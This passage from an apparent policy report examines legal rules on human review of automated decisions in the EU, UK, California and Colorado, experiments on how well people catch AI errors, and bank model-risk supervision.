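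In the roof example, the agency's position depends on how strongly the bank relies on the scores, so the clerk's 20 seconds might make no difference to it. If the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off, the agency is probably making automated decisions about them, even if the clerk spends ten minutes on each file.

The duty to explain suits the agency, since only the agency knows why the old debt lowered the score. The prohibition suits it less well, because lenders decide how much weight to give a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the lenders. If an agency sold identical scores to one bank that follows them almost automatically and another that treats them as one factor among many, Article 22 might cover only the scores sold to the first bank. The agency can reduce this uncertainty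 by requiring lenders to report how often they depart from its scores.

The same reasoning could apply to the software that scored the woman with the two-year career gap, if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score. But a software company that handles applicants' data only on the supermarket chain's instructions is not normally a controller, so the Article 22 duties would stay with the chain.

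### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling of 4 April 2023, Uber said that software checked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, these employees had to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

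The court held that Uber had breached Article 22 for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees, a team in Kraków, influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before making a final decision.

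Uber won on this point against the remaining driver because it had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court thought this made human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is a rough test, because a reviewer can interview someone and still follow the software, or study the evidence carefully without an interview. But Uber had given the court little other evidence. Its written protocols did not help, although they called for the kind of review that the law requires. Similarly, a bank whose manual tells clerks to read the whole file would still have to explain what this clerk contributed in 20 seconds.

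Uber also had to tell the three drivers more about how it had reached the decisions, and the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse completely. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported penalties of €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped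 the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so no court has given a final judgment on the fine.

The authority did not have to judge the quality of a review. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine still helps in judging reviews because it covers temporary blocks. A blocked driver loses income immediately, and a person who looks at the case later cannot give back the lost days. By the same logic, a bank that refuses loans automatically has already made an automated decision, even if a clerk re-examines the refusal after a complaint.

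### The rewording that the Council dropped

In late 2025, the European Commission tried to loosen Article 22 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data law, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. The new wording would have made clear that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. A bank could then have argued more easily that automated refusals were necessary for its loan contracts, even if it employed clerks who could read applications, and it would have had less reason to claim falsely that the clerks had read them.

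Governments in the Council of the EU moved away from the idea. The presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the change, which it had opposed, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments were still negotiating in May, when the presidency issued another compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The wider proposal also needs the European Parliament's agreement to become law, so Article 22 keeps its old wording for now.

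### Britain writes "meaningful" into the statute

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

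Anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as in credit scoring. So a British bank could not defend the roof refusal just by showing that the clerk had clicked "confirm". It would have to consider how much the credit score contributed to the refusal, which in this case was based almost entirely on the score.

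On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, lawyers advise employers that human involvement must be active and genuine. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The clerk may have had that authority, but her review would probably fail because she did not use the time or information that would have made it useful.

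Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The bank may automate the refusal, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let him comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

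This may help the roof applicant more than the clerk's review does, provided he knows his rights and uses them. If he asks for human intervention, an employee has to look at his case, and the applicant can point out that he has paid the debt. The clerk looked at his file without being asked but learned nothing from it. However, many people will not challenge a refusal, and the bank's earlier mistake will then go uncorrected.

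The ICO contacted more than 30 British employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The group is too small to show how common the problem is nationally. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) also cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

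### California's three conditions

California defines human involvement in more detail than either the EU or the UK. Its rules apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces a person if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which the reviewer must:

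- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The reviewer must meet all of these conditions. The clerk may understand the score and have the authority to approve the loan, but she fails the second condition because she never opened the bank statements. The bank would have a weak defence if it argued that its lending policy makes only the score relevant, since the statements would have exposed the mistake. Accepting that argument would also let any business make a review sufficient by telling the reviewer to ignore everything else. The definition sets no minimum time, though, so a regulator would have to show what the clerk left out rather than just point to the 20 seconds.

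A business covered by the rules must notify people, let them opt out in certain contexts and let them find out how it used the technology in a significant decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* gave 1 January 2026 as their expected start. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules. Banks may be exempt from it for another reason, since the state's privacy statute exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. The roof loan therefore illustrates the definition but may not show what a Californian bank would have to do.

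An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), was much broader and also covered technology that "substantially" facilitates human decisions. A bank whose clerks relied mainly on a score would probably have been covered even if the clerks also read the files. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. California thus moved away from the CJEU's approach in the SCHUFA case, which gave more weight to a score's influence than to the presence of a person at the bank.

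### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law also depends on influence, but many older guides describe an earlier law, the AI Act that the state passed in May 2024. That act was one of the first comprehensive state laws on AI. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and it drew a federal lawsuit and criticism from industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending.

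Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, on 14 May 2026. The 2024 Act "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general must adopt rules by the same date clarifying what organisations must disclose.

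The new law drops several duties from the 2024 Act and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, in areas that include lending. On an ordinary reading, the low score materially influenced the refusal of the roof loan. Giving the clerk another ten minutes would not change that unless her own assessment left the score with hardly any effect. Under this law, human review is mainly something a person can request after a bad result, and less a way for the bank to avoid the law.

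### The price of a token reviewer

A clerk who spends 20 seconds confirming each of a bank's 1,000 refusals needs less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 21 working days. If both kinds of review exempted the bank from the rules on automated decisions, it would have an obvious reason to choose the quicker one. The National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement lets them use automated decision-making technology in California while avoiding burdensome compliance work. That advice is accurate, so a lot of money depends on what counts as "sufficient".

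The table compares the clerk's actual review with two longer ones. The results show how each law would probably apply, since no court has decided these exact facts. The Californian row does not account for the exemption for financial data.

| Law | 20 seconds, score only | Ten minutes with the full file, but no power to change the result | Ten minutes with the full file and power to change the result |
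|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for the bank | Probably applies | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| GDPR, for the credit agency | Applies if low scores almost always lead to refusal | Applies if low scores almost always lead to refusal | Applies if low scores almost always lead to refusal |
| UK rules | Probably apply | Probably apply | Probably do not apply |
| California's rules | Probably apply | Apply | Do not apply if the clerk understands the score and analyses the file |
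| Colorado's new law | Probably applies | Probably applies | Applies if the score still materially influenced the result |

The EU, the UK and California try to prevent token human review by examining what the reviewer did. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to explain how its employees influenced decisions, and the GDPR supports this by requiring controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. British law requires organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, and its milder rules also give a bank less reason to pretend that its review is meaningful. California lists requirements that an investigator can check against a clerk's screen, training and permissions. The SCHUFA judgment and Colorado's law are harder to avoid because they depend on how the score affected the applicant.

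One argument for exempting decisions that a human has reviewed is that it rewards good review. If the rules applied whenever a score carried real weight, a bank would owe the same duties whether or not its clerks read the files, and would have one less reason to pay for the 21 days. But the exemption only rewards good review if someone can tell it from bad. Applicants cannot, because they get the same letter either way, and regulators usually get involved years later, as the Uber cases show.

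A sensible compromise would be to give everyone an explanation and a way to contest the result whenever a score materially influenced it, and to reserve stricter limits for decisions without a real reviewer. The bank would then gain much less from using a token clerk. To be exempt from the stricter limits, it should have to produce figures on how often its clerks depart from the recommendation, and some files that show why. If the clerks had confirmed all 1,000 refusals and left no notes, the bank would be in much the same position as Uber was in Amsterdam, with a written procedure but no example of a person using it.

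## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

A bank that can show how often its clerks depart from the software's recommendation has shown that they use their own judgement, but not that their judgement is better than the software's. Every oversight duty described so far assumes that a person can improve on the system. Researchers test this assumption by giving people outputs with known errors and counting how many they correct. Most results are discouraging for a lone reviewer, although people do far better on some tasks than on others.

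### When a review adds as many errors as it removes

Whether a review helps depends on three numbers. The system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after her review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part counts the errors she missed, and the second counts the errors she introduced.

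Suppose the hiring software sorts 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. A recruiter paid to review them all catches 40 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 950 correct results. She fixes 20 mistakes but adds 19, so the total falls only from 50 to 49, an error rate of 4.9 per cent.

A review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the recruiter must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one. She is 20 times as likely, so she barely helps. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the ratio only has to exceed 4, and she would cut the rate to 13.6 per cent. It has to exceed 99 when the error rate is 1 per cent, so she would raise that rate to about 2.6 per cent.

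A more accurate system leaves less for a reviewer to contribute even if her skill stays the same, and her skill may well decline too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. Rejecting a good manager may harm the chain much more than interviewing a poor one. If each mistake the recruiter catches is five times as harmful as each one she introduces, the ratio she has to exceed falls from 19 to 3.8. A chain that wants a human reviewer for this reason should specify which mistakes she is meant to catch.

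Many studies report only how many errors people catch, which can mislead because a recruiter who reversed every AI result would catch every mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

### How many planted errors people find

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed an automatic check in two, and code that passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that contained one, or 39 per cent, which is very close to the 40 per cent in the hiring example.

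In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

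Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Asking an overseer whether she is certain therefore reveals little about whether she caught the error. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the figures do not prove that slower reviewers notice more.

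Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall figure depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. It may also be too high for ordinary work, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. Participants seemed to become less vigilant after a task went well. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at most.

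A clearer interface does not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's record of its own work. People missed small but important errors in the usual long logs. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

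Doctors do not do much better than programmers at catching AI errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked physicians to review the replies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and did about equally badly with false statements and missing information. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

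In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Half the physicians saw the model's own suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model.

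The physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The two groups' preferred diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Even so, these doctors missed many errors despite 20 hours of training.

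An older experiment with mammograms separates the two effects a little better, because the same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent correctly when it was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the AI product was not real.

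The table applies the break-even condition to these results for a system assumed to get 5 per cent of its outputs wrong. The last column gives the largest share of correct outputs that each group could override before its review did more harm than good.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Break-even share of correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers checking an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | 2.1% |
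| Physicians checking draft messages (Biro and colleagues) | 25–33% | 1.3–1.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 2.4% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 1.0% |

These limits are hard to meet. A recruiter who caught errors at the physicians' rate would have to misjudge fewer than 18 of every 1,000 results that the software got right.

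### A person and a system against the better of the two

The results of a single experiment depend on which errors the researchers plant, so it helps to look at many experiments together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the recruiter does.

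They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. On average, AI improved people's work, but an organisation would have made fewer mistakes by using only the stronger of the two.

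The average conceals a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an AI system of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
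| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time. When people worked with its help, the error rate fell to 10 per cent for birds but rose to 31 per cent for hotel reviews. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one either.

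Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set. They found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work.

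In the new analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw much of a conclusion from. The new finding is still only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. But it suggests that having a person re-decide everything the software has decided is one of the less promising arrangements.

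AI advice can still help the people who receive it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that, in a test of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. A hospital with a reasonably accurate system would gain a lot from giving it to these readers. But the oversight laws depend on a separate question, which is whether the readers could make the system safer.

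### Hiring professionals and a biased system

The AI Act relies on human overseers both to keep decisions accurate and to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

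The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of prediction model on these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

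Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the generic models as often as others followed the fair ones. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With a generic model, the professionals favoured men.

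Yet even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the software constantly, but not in the cases where it discriminated. In terms of the formula, they seem to have overridden good and bad recommendations at similar rates. A reviewer who does that makes any system worse if it is right more than half the time.

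People may often trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training that only warns recruiters about automation bias could therefore increase *f* along with *c*.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The employer controls the guidelines, the guidance and the feedback. In the supermarket chain's case, an instruction to recheck any low score that followed a career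 gap would have given the woman who cared for her father a better chance than a general warning about bias.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading, but real recruitment involves much more than choosing between applicants on six listed characteristics. The professionals thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular circumstances, and the experiment told them hardly anything about those circumstances.

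### Accountable for speed or for being right

One obvious remedy is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. Psychologists tried this in the 1990s with simulated flight tasks. Skitka first measured how often people miss a computer aid's errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students watched gauges and a map while steering, and half of them had a computer aid that announced most events. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about four of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate.

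A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must verify. Students explicitly trained about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But the training did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. This matters for the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias, because awareness appears to protect better against bad advice than against omissions. A recruiter who knows about the bias may question a strange rejection but not check for applicants the software failed to show her.

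The result for pairs is weaker evidence about the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, which requires separate checks. Skitka's crews shared one screen and one task, so each member could rely on the other.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation errors. People missed fewer events and followed fewer bad instructions when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people must answer for matters. A recruiter whose manager asks only how many applications she has cleared is accountable for speed, and the study gives no reason to think that this makes her more careful.

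The effect was weaker with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots trained on computerised cockpits and found no significant effect on their performance in test scenarios. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but that finding came from a later look at the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable. The lack of a significant effect from imposed accountability is a reason to doubt that employers can make staff vigilant just by writing accountability into a job description.

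The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many organisations add this extra work by asking for a written reason when an employee overrides the system but not when she agrees. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of both cases would make disagreeing no more work than agreeing, and would give the employer evidence for judging accuracy.

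To hold the recruiter accountable for accuracy, the chain has to find out which of her decisions were right and tell her, which costs money. This has little to do with blaming her after a scandal. If she is often wrong because she has ninety seconds per application, the chain is at fault.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from the older experiments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), he argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies also do harm because they create "a false sense of security", so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject, and because they let agencies avoid accountability by pointing to the human in charge.

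Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly refuses one family in ten. The public would probably object if no one reviewed the software's decisions. If the office promises that an official will review every refusal, the public has less reason to object, and the office may buy the software. If the official then catches only a third of the wrong refusals, most of the wrongly refused families are worse off than if the office had never made the promise.

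Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would shift the burden from the official overseeing the algorithm to the institution, which chose it and can reject it.

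The main reply is that review sometimes works very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain, and with so many errors to find, the break-even condition is easy to meet. Even here, information the software leaves out is harder to spot because it is not on the page.

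Better design can also help physicians catch the kind of errors that fooled those in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, as well as a score and a traffic light for each suggestion. The score came from three AI models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. Much of the gain presumably came from the extra models, whose score showed physicians which suggestions to check.

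Feedback may help too. The programmers who worked with the coding agent saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second half. But they may also have improved because they were getting used to the tasks or had begun to expect tricks.

The worst results may also not apply to workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on subjects they had no stake in or knowledge of, while the four that found no automation bias all tested experts on their own kind of task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes, as a weakness, that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. But expertise only reduces the problem, since planted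 errors still lowered the scores of physicians in the recent trials, who were experts doing something close to their own work.

Green's argument is therefore most convincing where the system is more accurate than the reviewer, its errors are rare and plausible, and the reviewer sees only what the system shows. It is also strong when applied to bias, which usually becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. His critics' case is stronger where the reviewer is good at the task, has information the software lacks, and has time to use it. This fits Gaube and colleagues' view that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer's interventions work.

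His proposal holds up even where he is too pessimistic, because it requires evidence about the particular task. A private employer has no democratic process to go through, but it can still gather that evidence. Before relying on its recruiters, the supermarket chain could test them on old applications at their normal pace and measure both *c* and *f*. If they fell short of break-even, the chain could stop asking them to approve every result. It could instead have them decide applications from people with unusual careers before seeing any score, and assign someone else to look for patterns in the rest.

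## Named managers: bank supervision and the EU code for large AI models

Large banks already have specialists who look for patterns across thousands of decisions. A bank may run hundreds of statistical models that set credit limits, price loans and flag suspicious payments, and it could never pay enough people to check every output properly. Bank supervisors therefore want to know who owns each model, who tests it and which executive answers for it. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful AI models takes a similar approach to the companies that build them.

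### Owner, validator and board

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the best-known version in April 2011, in guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 separated three jobs. The business unit that relies on a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Validators, who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval, test it. The board and senior managers set the bank's policy on models and decide how much risk to accept. In the roof-loan case, the head of consumer lending would own the scoring model, and a team outside the lending department would validate it. The clerk who confirmed the refusal in 20 seconds would only be a user, and her confirmation would not count as validation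 of the model.

Supervisors call the critical part of this work "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to make others act. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange. An analyst may correctly find that the scoring model relies on out-of-date debt records, but the finding has no effect if the head of lending ignores it. If the bank accepts the finding, it corrects thousands of decisions, whereas the clerk could have corrected one.

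One of the validators' main tools is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 4 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, and 9 per cent do. The owner then has to find out why, and may have to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank should also keep an inventory of its models, and a record of the validators' recommendations and the responses to them. An examiner can start with that record to check whether challenge works, since it shows whether a validator's objection ever led to a change in a model.

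In lending, outcomes analysis can use data on defaults to identify loans that the bank should have refused, but those data contain almost nothing about applicants it should have approved. The man who had repaid his debt, for example, never got his loan, so the bank will never learn that he would have repaid it. A bank could partly make up for this by rechecking the credit records of a random sample of refused applicants.

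It has limited reason to do so under this guidance, which defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", with examples such as financial losses and errors in the accounts. When a refused applicant borrows elsewhere, the bank loses a little interest income. The method is good at finding errors, but supervisors designed it to keep banks sound, so applicants benefit mainly when their interests match the bank's.

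### What American supervisors loosened in 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation and clear roles, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

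The revision also puts less weight on reporting lines. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and the text sets out no separate duties for the board. This is defensible, because a knowledgeable colleague in the same department may find more faults than a remote department that barely understands the model. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart who reports to whom, while rigour takes much longer to judge. A head of lending who chooses her own validator may also choose someone unlikely to object, although the guidance tells banks to watch for such conflicts of interest.

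Banks and their service providers may keep following the old guidance out of habit. They had relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison. The agencies withdrew several related documents on the same day, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

The biggest gap in the guidance is generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies left out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that scores the roof loan with a conventional statistical model has detailed advice on testing it. If the bank instead has a language model read the applicant's statements and recommend a decision, it has to work out suitable controls from its own general risk policies.

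The agencies had a reason to wait before covering generative AI, which is harder to test. Validators know how to compare a predicted default rate with a real one, but a language model can word its answer differently each time, and one answer may contain several claims of different kinds. However, the division of duties between owner, validator and senior management depends little on the type of model, so the agencies could have kept those roles for generative AI and left the testing methods for later. In April they were planning a public request for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds they had left out.

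### An executive who answers by name

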